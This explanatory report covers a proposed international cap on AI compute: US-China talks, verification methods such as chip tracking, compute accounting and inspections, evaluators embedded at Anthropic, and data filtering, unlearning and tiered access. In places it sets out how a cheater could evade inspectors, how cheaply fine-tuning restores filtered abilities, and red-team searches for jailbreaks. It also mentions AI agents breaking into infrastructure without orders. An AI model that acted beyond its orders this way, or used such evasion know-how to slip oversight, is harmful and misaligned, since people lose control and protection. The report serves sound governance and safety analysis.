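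Chip controls make cheating on an agreement easier to deter because they lengthen the response window, but they also give China a reason to see any limit as an attempt to hold it back. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asks what cooperation on safety would even look like if the United States keeps restricting China's compute. *The IAEA Solution*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models the opposite approach, in which the country behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange. Such a pact can sometimes enforce itself, because the country behind would lose the benefits if it broke its promise. American policy currently offers China few such benefits.

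### What have the two governments said and done?

Neither government has said it wants to slow down. After Amodei's September essay, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Guo called for open and inclusive development. Amodei's essay was easy for Beijing to dismiss because it asked for cooperation with China and also for continued chip restrictions on China.

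Before Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports that Xi was more measured, saying that AI must always stay under human control. That is compatible with either a cap or carrying on as before.

The visit produced an agreement to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House and the Chinese State Council announced this in almost identical passages, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House called the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's name for AI in general, and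 said that both leaders had agreed on that term. The Chinese text still uses the term "AI".

The announcement left open what counts as an incident and who would answer a call. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks whether a stolen model or a market crash would qualify. If an AI agent broke into the other country's infrastructure without orders, as OpenAI's agents did elsewhere this year, a government could use the channel to explain that it had not ordered an attack. Under a cap, a government could also use it to ask about suspicious activity before restarting its own programme, which would reduce the danger from false alarms. But the channel doesn't give either side a way to discover a breakout.

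When the leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19, AI was one of several subjects, including trade and Iran. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to involve humans in any military decision that AI makes and not to let it act autonomously in major military operations. Bessent also said the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. Earlier in the month, he had said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, which would be a modest start on the shared measurements a cap needs.

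Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes it easier for him to allow these discussions, but calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The record since September supports Chan. The two governments have promised to talk about risks while competing over the chips that a treaty would have to limit. Trump has also dismissed fears that AI threatens humanity. In Gan's model, a government that sees no danger gains much less from the agreement. Even at the start of a pause, with a 12-month response window, such a government would accept and keep the agreement only if monitoring cost less than a quarter of what Gan assumes.

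### What would restraint by one side achieve?

A country that slows down alone also slows its followers to some extent. In the simplified example, the follower initially gains a point a month. Three months after the leader halts, the follower is gaining two-thirds of a point a month, and after six months, less than half a point. But the effect takes time, because followers are still absorbing what the leader has already done. A three-month halt shrinks a six-point lead by 2.5 points.

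In Gan's model, a follower that relies wholly on its own research needs six months to close a six-month gap, while one that mostly copies needs 12. The two estimates of how long the United States could stop before China caught up, six months and about a year, therefore imply different views of how much China relies on copying.

If copying dominates, a halt by the leader could do a lot of good. In Gan's simulation of the AI Futures Project's scenario, a 12-month pause by the leader alone, with safety research throughout, lowers the chance of global catastrophe from 80% to 29%. A mutual pause of the same length lowers it only slightly further, to 27%. The main advantage of an agreement is that it allows a longer pause, and 24 months would lower the risk to 7%.

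These results assume that whichever country finishes first somehow ends the danger from the other's AI. If it doesn't, the risk is 99% in a race, 94% after a 12-month halt by the leader and 79% after a 24-month mutual pause. A leader that halted for all 12 months would end level with its rival and have no time left to respond, so in practice it would have to restart sooner.

How a country slows down also affects the risk. Two of the AI Futures Project's options for American law increase the danger in the simulation if China keeps racing. A ceiling on monthly risk raises the chance of global catastrophe from 80% to 97%, and a rule that AI researchers must use older models raises it to 87%. Both slow the leader mostly near the end, when the systems are most dangerous, which gives the follower time to catch up with equally dangerous systems and weaker safety. Fixed shares of compute, with 5%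 for capability research and 25% for safety, spread the delay more evenly and lower the risk to 41%. A country acting alone therefore has a reason to prefer compute shares, although the ranking may differ under an agreement that binds both countries.

A single company that stops advancing is more likely to be overtaken than a country that does. Its nearest competitors are only a few months behind and have large research programmes of their own, so they depend less on copying the leader and would slow down less if it stopped. A rule for the whole American industry would bind those competitors too, leaving Chinese companies as the nearest rivals outside it. They have less access to advanced chips and probably rely more on American progress.

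## Could a breach of the cap be detected?

Cheating on a cap takes chips, electricity and staff, and inspectors can look for all three. They don't have to be certain of finding them. In Gan's example, a 32% chance of discovery in time was enough to make cheating unprofitable. How hard that is depends largely on the level of the cap, because a low cap forbids training runs small enough to hide.

### How big is a forbidden training run?

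The number of chips a training run needs is

N = C / (r × t)

where C is the run's total compute in FLOP, r is the number of useful operations each chip performs per second, and t is the length of the run in seconds. Suppose again that an H100 performs 10^15 useful operations a second, and that it draws 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and the cooling. A run of 10^26 FLOP over three months, or about 7.8 million seconds, then needs about 13,000 chips and 18 megawatts, roughly the average consumption of 15,000 American homes.

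| Size of run | Over 3 months | Over 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 130,000 chips, 180 MW | 32,000 chips, 44 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP | 13,000 chips, 18 MW | 3,200 chips, 4.4 MW |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1,300 chips, 1.8 MW | 320 chips, 0.44 MW |
| 10^24 FLOP | 130 chips, 0.18 MW | 32 chips, 0.04 MW |

Reaching Aguirre's ceiling of 10^27 FLOP would take a site that draws 180 megawatts, which a government would struggle to hide. Miotti and MIRI both chose a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. A violator could reach that in a year with 32 chips, which fit in four servers. Idle time would raise these figures, and newer chips would lower them.

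A cheat could also spread a large training run over many sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that better distributed methods could let groups of about 5,000 chips do a large run together. Three such groups could finish 10^26 FLOP in 11 weeks if they lost no time to communication. Inspectors may therefore have to monitor fairly small data centres too.

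Spreading the chips across more sites gives inspectors more chances to discover the cheating. Suppose the 13,000 chips are in 100 buildings and inspectors have an independent 1% chance of noticing each building. They then have a 63% chance of noticing at least one (1 − 0.99^100). If the chance per building is only 0.2%, that falls to 18%.

### Finding the chips

Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory instead of relying on a search for secret buildings. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so the count would start in only a few places. Owners would declare the chips they already have. Inspectors would visit, count them and install cameras to make sure that none were removed. States could begin immediately if they were willing to let foreign inspectors in.

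The main weakness is chips that someone smuggled or hid before the count. Scott Alexander estimated that inspectors would miss about 1.5% of existing chips. That is 15,000 of every million chips in the world, enough for a training run of 10^26 FLOP in under three months. The earlier inspectors start counting, the better they can verify a cap, because chips they track from the factory don't add to the number they are unsure about.

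Chips could also report their own location. A chip would answer signals from servers around the world, and the delay would limit how far away it could be. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. This needs no visit but reveals only a rough location. Each chip would prove its identity with a secret cryptographic key, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart think the method would probably need better protection against tampering, and either new chips or a second processor beside each old one.

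### What are the declared data centres running?

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to check what the chips do. In "compute accounting", a data centre keeps a log of its work, inspectors verify the log, and the operator shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

The lower the cap, the more of a data centre's chip-hours the operator would have to account for. A run of 10^26 FLOP over a year would occupy 3.2% of a data centre with 100,000 H100s, so the operator would have to account for about 97% of its chip-hours to rule one out. To rule out a run of 10^24 FLOP, it would have to account for more than 99.96%.

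Inspectors could check the log by repeating a random sample of jobs and comparing the results. If 3% of the jobs are false and a repeat always exposes a false one, inspectors have a 95% chance of catching the operator with 100 repeats. If only 0.03% are false, they need about 10,000 repeats for the same chance. They also need a computing cluster that both sides trust not to leak the code, which Scher and Thiergart say would be hard to achieve. Measuring power use would be less intrusive, but Scher and Thiergart doubt it could reliably distinguish training from other work if a state tried to disguise the training.

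They are more hopeful about restricting the connections between chips. When many chips train one model, they constantly exchange large updates to its weights, whereas a chip that answers questions mostly sends out text. Inspectors could let groups of 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but only slowly with the outside. For example, an update for a model with 100 billion weights might take up 200 gigabytes. Sending it once over a link limited to one megabyte a second would take more than two days, but the same link could carry roughly ten million words of text a minute. Inspectors would need physical access but wouldn't have to see any code.

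This would work much better for a high cap than for a low one. A group of 128 H100s working alone would need about 25 years to reach 10^26 FLOP, but only three months to reach 10^24. Compressing the updates would also make it less effective.

Most of these tools are unfinished. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version of a secure add-on processor in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. It would save snapshots of a chip's memory to compare with the log. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, June 2026) still described checks on chip use as needing significant research and development.

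### Six layers, and the problem of hidden sites

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of verification, so that a cheater would have to defeat all of them to avoid detection.

| Layer | How it works | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of their own activity | Some versions are common, but most of the work remains | States may not trust whoever made the chip |
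| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted read the traffic between chips | Needs development, though some versions could fit existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Meters estimate total computation, to compare with the log | Needs development, though it could fit existing chips | Needs separate clusters that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Ready | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
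| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Ready | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking | In use for other purposes | Hard to prove a finding to other countries |

Devices attached to declared chips can't detect what undeclared chips are doing. Finding a hidden site would therefore depend mainly on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies, with some help from satellite images. Three independent methods, each with a 12% chance of exposing the site in time, would together reach the 32% in Gan's example. These three are not fully independent, because they all rely partly on people who know about the project. A government that kept the team small and isolated would weaken all of them at once.

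A treaty can penalize states for obstructing inspectors. Baker and colleagues suggest treating a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, or as a sign of one. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No member has ever demanded one, so nobody knows whether a major power would open a sensitive site.

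Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI, by which they mean thousands of chips working for several months. Their finding supports the view that a cap around 10^26 FLOP or higher is feasible. It has little bearing on a cap of 10^24 FLOP, which a cheater could break with a few dozen chips.

### Testing a rival's models

A cap on capability would require states to test each other's models. Inspectors would have to know that they were testing the right model, but the owner would not want to hand over the weights, and the inspectors would not want to reveal the test questions. Some chips can already run a program in a sealed area of memory that neither party can read. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the test there and checking that the code and weights match those the owner used in training or deployment.

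Simple versions were close to ready in 2024, but existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. The test could also understate what the model can do, as any capability score can, and inspectors can't test a model they don't know about. Scher would use such tests mainly as an alarm. If a country had stopped training and research, an unexplained improvement in its models would give inspectors a reason to investigate.

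### Why research is harder to check than chips

A fixed cap on compute allows more capable AI as methods improve, so MIRI's draft also bans some research. Scher, who co-wrote the draft, examines how states could verify that ban.

New AI methods can often be developed with very little hardware. Scher cites Peter Barnett's analysis of the new methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers worked out about half of them with fewer than eight H100s' worth of computing capacity, or roughly 10^21 FLOP, which eight H100s could perform in a day and a half. Scher knows of no technique that could reliably find every cluster of this size, and MIRI's draft would let people keep twice as many chips outside monitored facilities.

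Researchers have to run large experiments to learn which of their ideas matter, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. Large experiments give inspectors more to find, which makes a breach easier to detect. There are also few people to watch. Scher estimates that tens of thousands could contribute to frontier research, and speculates that if such research became a crime, the effort going into it might fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level.

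Suppose the number of researchers fell by 90% and the rate of progress fell in proportion. Methods that had been improving sixfold a year would then improve by only about 20% a year (6^0.1), and it would take nearly 39 years, instead of less than four, before a cap of 10^24 FLOP allowed what 10^27 allows now. This estimate is optimistic because researchers often duplicate each other's work, so losing 90% of them would probably slow progress by less than 90%.

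A greater problem is that AI can increasingly do the research. A secret project once needed rare experts, any of whom might reveal it. If AI can replace them, the project needs only chips and a copy of a capable model. Scher therefore considers hidden data centres the hardest problem, and this problem has become more pressing as companies use AI for more of their research.

Scher lists 28 possible mechanisms. Eight are for secret projects, twelve for declared organisations such as former frontier developers, five for monitored chips, and three for keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading. Scher judges whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the best ways to find secret projects. Countries could reward whistleblowers as the SEC, the American financial regulator, does. It pays them 10–30% of the penalties that result from their reports, and has paid out more than $2 billion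 since 2010. Countries could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

In declared organisations, an AI tool could screen code and experiment logs and send only suspicious cases to a human inspector. But inspectors would have to know that the tool received all the code and that nobody had tricked it. Full-time auditors could also work on site, as government inspectors have done at every US nuclear power plant since 1978.

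One proposal is to review the methods used in every training run on monitored clusters. A secret team might discover a new method with eight chips, but it would want thousands to exploit it. If inspectors controlled nearly all the large clusters and looked for unfamiliar methods, the team could not use those clusters without being detected. This protects a cap even when inspectors never find the research. It fails if the team has a large enough cluster of its own, or if the new method needs only a small one.

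Some of the other mechanisms are unattractive because lie detectors are unreliable and a government could use search warrants and employee surveillance against its political opponents. Scher is unsure how easily countries could verify a research ban. They could probably stop open, well-funded work at known companies, but they would be much less sure about a small state project that used AI researchers.

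### What inspections give away

A state that wants to comply may still refuse inspectors. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain this as a trade-off between transparency and security. Monitoring has to reveal enough to reassure the rival, but not enough to give it a military advantage. If any monitoring that would expose cheating would also reveal more than a state can safely accept, the two sides reach no agreement, even though both would prefer to spend less on weapons. One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, where information that helped inspectors find forbidden weapons could also help the United States choose targets.

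A list of data centres given to inspectors would also show a rival where to attack, which matters if states plan to sabotage each other's projects, as MAIM assumes they will. Inspectors might also learn an important training method, which could help the rival build a better model if it leaked. Counting a state's missiles doesn't transfer them to a rival in this way.

A lower cap is harder to verify without sacrificing privacy. Confirming that a data centre has not done a run of 10^24 FLOP means accounting for nearly everything it does, whereas a 10^27 limit can be checked with much more privacy. MIRI's low cap provides a larger margin of safety against dangerous AI, but it requires rivals to expose more of their work.

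Much of the technical research on verification tries to avoid the trade-off by designing checks that answer a single question and reveal nothing else. If the connections between groups of chips are slow, inspectors can tell that a large training run is impractical without seeing what the chips are doing. A sealed test reveals a model's score but not its weights. With either check, each side still has to trust that the other hasn't built a back door into the device used. Neutral clusters and jointly designed hardware would help, but countries would need to start building them years before a treaty.

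Megan Lamberth and Paul Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) distinguishes whether states want a limit from whether they could make one work. The second depends on whether the limit is clear, whether states can verify it and how many countries have to take part. Limits on most military uses of AI are hard to verify, since a drone can look the same from outside whatever software it runs. A compute cap does better on all three counts because it is a number, it applies to hardware that inspectors can count, and the United States, China and the countries that make advanced chips could enforce much of it. But the cap would have to change regularly as AI methods improve, and each change would reopen the negotiation.

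### Evaluators inside companies

A government can inspect its own companies without exposing its defences to a foreign rival. It can also do more than count chips, because evaluators can see the models, talk to staff and read internal documents. Embedded evaluators, the first step in Amodei's pacing plan, are meant to do this continuously. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says they would observe models during training, follow decisions about how to build and release them, and check that the company kept its safety commitments.

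Anthropic announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture in September, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR staff received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes a three-tier system. Evaluators in the lowest tier need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission. METR is so far the only evaluator in the top tier.

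Anthropic can't veto METR's publications under this arrangement. It can remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks, but those inspectors have legal powers, whereas Anthropic invited METR and wrote the terms.

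It is also difficult to ensure that evaluators are independent of the companies they assess. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in those companies. METR accepts donations but no payment for its evaluations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with developers. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

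### METR's review of Anthropic

A separate METR review, which began before the embedded arrangement, shows what outsiders can learn with unusually good access. METR investigated whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research from August 12 to October 29, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's account of what it saw at Anthropic. Anthropic shared test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, records of improvements in its methods, staff surveys and internal documents. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff, though the interviews excluded some particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive to share.

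METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's internal capability index, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI in research. On that estimate, AI use alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate.

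An inspector enforcing a cap who tracked only training compute would have missed the acceleration. Anyone who saw only the models on sale might have missed it too, because, as Mowshowitz notes, the public models can be read as showing no lasting change of pace. The change becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October.

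METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's progress has sped up is still too imprecise to enforce a strict limit. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). If a law forbade a company from doubling its pace of progress, METR could not have said with confidence whether Anthropic had broken it. In informal polls, employees said the newest model made them about 12 times as productive on average, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

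A dispute over one of Anthropic's thresholds shows how much such imprecision can matter. In August the company published a document saying that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version called it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone who read only the public version would have had less reason to suspect this.

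METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and the terms of the review let the company redact anything that was not already public. Anthropic removed most of METR's best evidence, a detailed description of the data, and the analysis of what might slow further progress. The public can therefore read that METR saw no major bottleneck in the next 12 months, a conclusion it was not confident in, but can't check its reasoning. By contrast, in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR said that redactions had not affected its conclusions except where noted.

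Anthropic's Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. This is Coe and Vaynman's trade-off within one industry. The concern is reasonable, since publishing the methods could speed up the race. It justifies hiding the evidence from competitors, but not from a regulator that can keep secrets. Mowshowitz backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and wants lawmakers to ask for the full report.

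## Can AI be limited for some uses and left unrestricted for others?

A cap on all AI capability would hold back medicine and ordinary software as well as dangerous uses. A limit on only the abilities that people fear would be easier to accept. A developer might build a model that is weak in certain fields, or offer one strong model with different permissions for different customers. Governments might allow civilian uses and restrict military ones.

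### Narrow systems and general ones

A narrow AI system does one kind of task. A chess program can beat any human player but can't write a letter, and Google DeepMind's AlphaFold only predicts the shapes of proteins. A limit on general AI could leave such systems unrestricted, because they can't do AI research or plan a cyberattack.

Narrow systems can still be dangerous. Protein language models learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins instead of from text. They help researchers develop medicines, but they could also help someone design a more harmful virus.

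General models are also starting to outperform narrow ones in their own fields. Anthropic asked several models to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a step in designing gene therapies. Its general Mythos-class models beat specialised protein language models without being explicitly trained for the task. A developer therefore can't count on keeping an ability out of a general model just by not training for it.

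### Removing a subject before training

Data filtering goes further by deleting text about a subject before pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with biology that might help someone make a weapon. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (weights), on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of specialist words, which was about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage. A gentler filter used a small AI classifier to check those documents and restore the ones it classified as harmless.

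| Test | No filter | Strictest filter | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-related biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 25% |
| Weapons-related biology, each answer rated separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | About 25% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | |

On the harder biology test, the filtered model did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice test it kept more than half of its advantage over guessing, perhaps because the wording of the options still gives clues. Filtering hardly changed general ability, and some of the gentler filters slightly raised the general average. It added less than 1% to the cost of training. But these were weak models, and even the unfiltered one got most of the biology questions wrong, so it is still unclear how well filtering would work on frontier models.

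Deleting whole documents can discard useful text, since an article may contain only one dangerous paragraph. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve biology, the most closely related subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It lost a little ability in biology and no measurable ability in other subjects. It predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute, compared with about one-thirtieth for document filtering.

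Filtering had a larger effect on larger models, which is encouraging for frontier developers. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses.

### How cheaply someone can put it back

Some developers publish their models' weights, which lets anyone fine-tune the models, or train them further on text of their choice. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of weapons-related biology. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps, whereas safeguards added after training usually fail within several hundred.

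That is a big improvement, but 305 million tokens is less than a thousandth of what the models were trained on. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the computing for such an attack costs less than $100. Good data might cost far more. The researchers who compiled the biology texts spent over $200,000, though that also covered similar material on other subjects and the accompanying tests.

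Maiwald and colleagues ran their own experiment on protein models, for which most of the relevant data is public. They trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Larger models predict the effects of mutations better, and filtering reduced this improvement mostly for viral proteins, as the researchers intended. The filtered models gained 36% as much from the increase in size as the unfiltered ones did for viral proteins, and 99% as much for other proteins.

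Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored the average performance on viruses. For the largest model, this took at most 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, or less than $80 of time on H100 chips. MIRI's draft treaty would leave training runs of up to 10^22 FLOP unsupervised, about 400 times that amount. No compute cap proposed so far would stop someone from undoing this filter.

Developers may be able to make such attacks more expensive. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text and also periodically trained the model to get worse at predicting it. A one-billion-parameter model then needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text to recover as it did after filtering alone. If the same factor applied to the protein models, which nobody has tested, the $80 attack would cost about $1,600, which might deter a hobbyist but not a government.

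An attacker may not need to retrain the model. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models scientific abstracts that contained the answers, and the models then answered well. Another safeguard, which scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous text, blocked this attack but failed when the researchers also fine-tuned the model.

Filtering training data is more useful when the developer keeps the model's weights private and can supervise any fine-tuning. But a state that wanted the missing ability could train its own model on the deleted text, so a treaty could not rely on filtering alone.

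### Removing a subject after training

Unlearning is an attempt to remove knowledge from a trained model, usually by adjusting its weights until it answers questions on the subject badly. This takes much less compute than training a new model, but it tends to hide the knowledge instead of erasing it. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, recovering medical ability took one-thirteenth as much text after a leading unlearning method as after token filtering.

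*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of these methods, concludes that nobody can yet certify that knowledge has been removed from a model and not just hidden. A country could therefore show inspectors a model that failed every test of a forbidden ability, then restore the ability after they left.

A newer approach trains a model so that sensitive knowledge can be removed later. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) add a small module to a network for each sensitive subject. When the training text is about virology, for example, the virology module always learns from it, but the rest of the network only sometimes does. Much of the specialised knowledge ends up in the module, which the developer can later switch off.

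Researchers trained an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Each of the four modules can be switched on or off, so one training run can produce 16 versions of the model. A developer who filtered the training data instead would have to train each version separately. Switching off a module removed about as much ability as filtering did, and a small amount of fine-tuning restored no more of that ability than it did after filtering.

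The modules had a clear advantage when half of the training text had no subject labels, as might happen with a messy real dataset. Filtered models still did as well on the forbidden subjects as an ordinary model 85% of the way through its training. With modules, the figure was 60%, which is still a lot of forbidden knowledge.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes a similar scheme for models made of many specialised parts, or "experts". The developer would give authorised users the full model and remove the hazardous experts from the public version. Roland and colleagues caution that it may be impossible to separate two abilities cleanly if they overlap too much.

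### Why some abilities resist separation

Cyber defence overlaps with attack almost completely. A defender has to find a flaw before fixing it, and often confirms the flaw by writing a program that exploits it, which is the same program an attacker needs. Much of the skill is ordinary programming, so a model that is good at writing and understanding code will probably be good at breaking it.

The newsletter article *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Anthropic intentionally kept cybersecurity tasks out of the training of Claude Opus 5. The company still sends requests that look like cyber risks to an older model, Opus 4.8, which suggests that it didn't expect the omission to remove Opus 5's cybersecurity ability.

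Safety research and capability research overlap in a similar way. A researcher studying whether a model hides its goals has to design experiments, write training code and interpret the results, and so does one trying to make the model stronger. Safety research can also produce methods that make models more useful. Researchers worried about safety helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer. It became one of the main methods for turning base models into useful products.

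Filtering training data works best on facts that appear in a small part of it, such as how a particular virus spreads. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says filtering seems to be more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as unresolved whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data, which filters would not remove.

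Selective removal is of limited use against an arms race because the abilities that drive the race, such as programming, reasoning and AI research, are the hardest to separate from what customers want. Developers could remove virology knowledge from every model they sell, which would make biological attacks harder, and still compete just as fiercely.

### One model at several levels of access

A developer that can't remove an ability from a model can still restrict who uses the model. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) describes it as a general-purpose model that had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic kept it from the public to give the software industry time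 to prepare.

Anthropic gave a preview of its Claude Mythos model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. The programme started with nearly 50 partners, and Anthropic later invited about 150 more, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

In June, Anthropic released a stronger model under two names, Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for vetted organisations. In Fable 5, separate AI classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation and redirect them to Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. The newsletter article *Behold Mythos!* says the classifiers also flag requests about building cutting-edge AI.

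| Who is asking | Cybersecurity | Biology and chemistry | Most other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers most requests | Full model |
| Vetted security teams | Full model | Safeguards stay on | Full model |
| Vetted biologists | Safeguards stay on | Full model | Full model |
| Anthropic | Full model | Full model | Full model |

The safeguards were fairly strong at launch. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past the safeguards on any request, and found none, but the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent them all, so it aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch attackers before they do much harm. It also keeps records of all use for 30 days, partly to spot attacks spread over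 many requests.

The classifiers mostly restrict honest users. Anthropic said they intervened in less than 5% of sessions. If they intervened in 5% and one session in 10,000 were malicious, 499 of every 500 interventions would affect a harmless user, even if the classifiers caught every malicious session. This is tolerable when the weaker model can still help, but a biologist working on a vaccine loses the best tool available unless Anthropic approves an application.

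Governments can also decide who gets access. Anthropic temporarily suspended both models after the launch. *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations after the US government approved, and announced that export controls on the model had been lifted. By November, security teams and life scientists could apply to use the newer Mythos 5.2 through separate verification programmes. OpenAI started a similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026.

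These schemes limit access but leave the capability with the developer. Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with classifiers that run as separate programs, so anyone who stole its weights would have Mythos 5. The abilities that once justified a restricted release also spread to ordinary products. On one of Anthropic's tests of cyber skills, Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% without safeguards, while the restricted Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%. A regulator enforcing a cap would have to test the underlying model, because the public version would often pass cyber questions to a weaker model and appear less capable than it is.

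Filtering could make the public tier more secure. Rathi and Radford suggest offering a filtered model to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users. O'Brien and colleagues instead suggest giving everyone a filtered model and letting trusted users connect it to a library of sensitive documents. The developer then wouldn't need a fully trained dangerous model. This approach would suit subjects that depend on facts, such as virology, much better than hacking.

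Tiered access can reduce misuse without holding back most customers, but it does little to slow an arms race. A company can sell the restricted version while using the full model to build the next one, unless a separate rule limits the use of AI in AI research.

### What nuclear power shows about civilian and military use

Governments have tried for decades to allow nuclear power while preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, even though the two share most of their technology. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Many power reactors need fuel enriched to about 4%, and weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90%.

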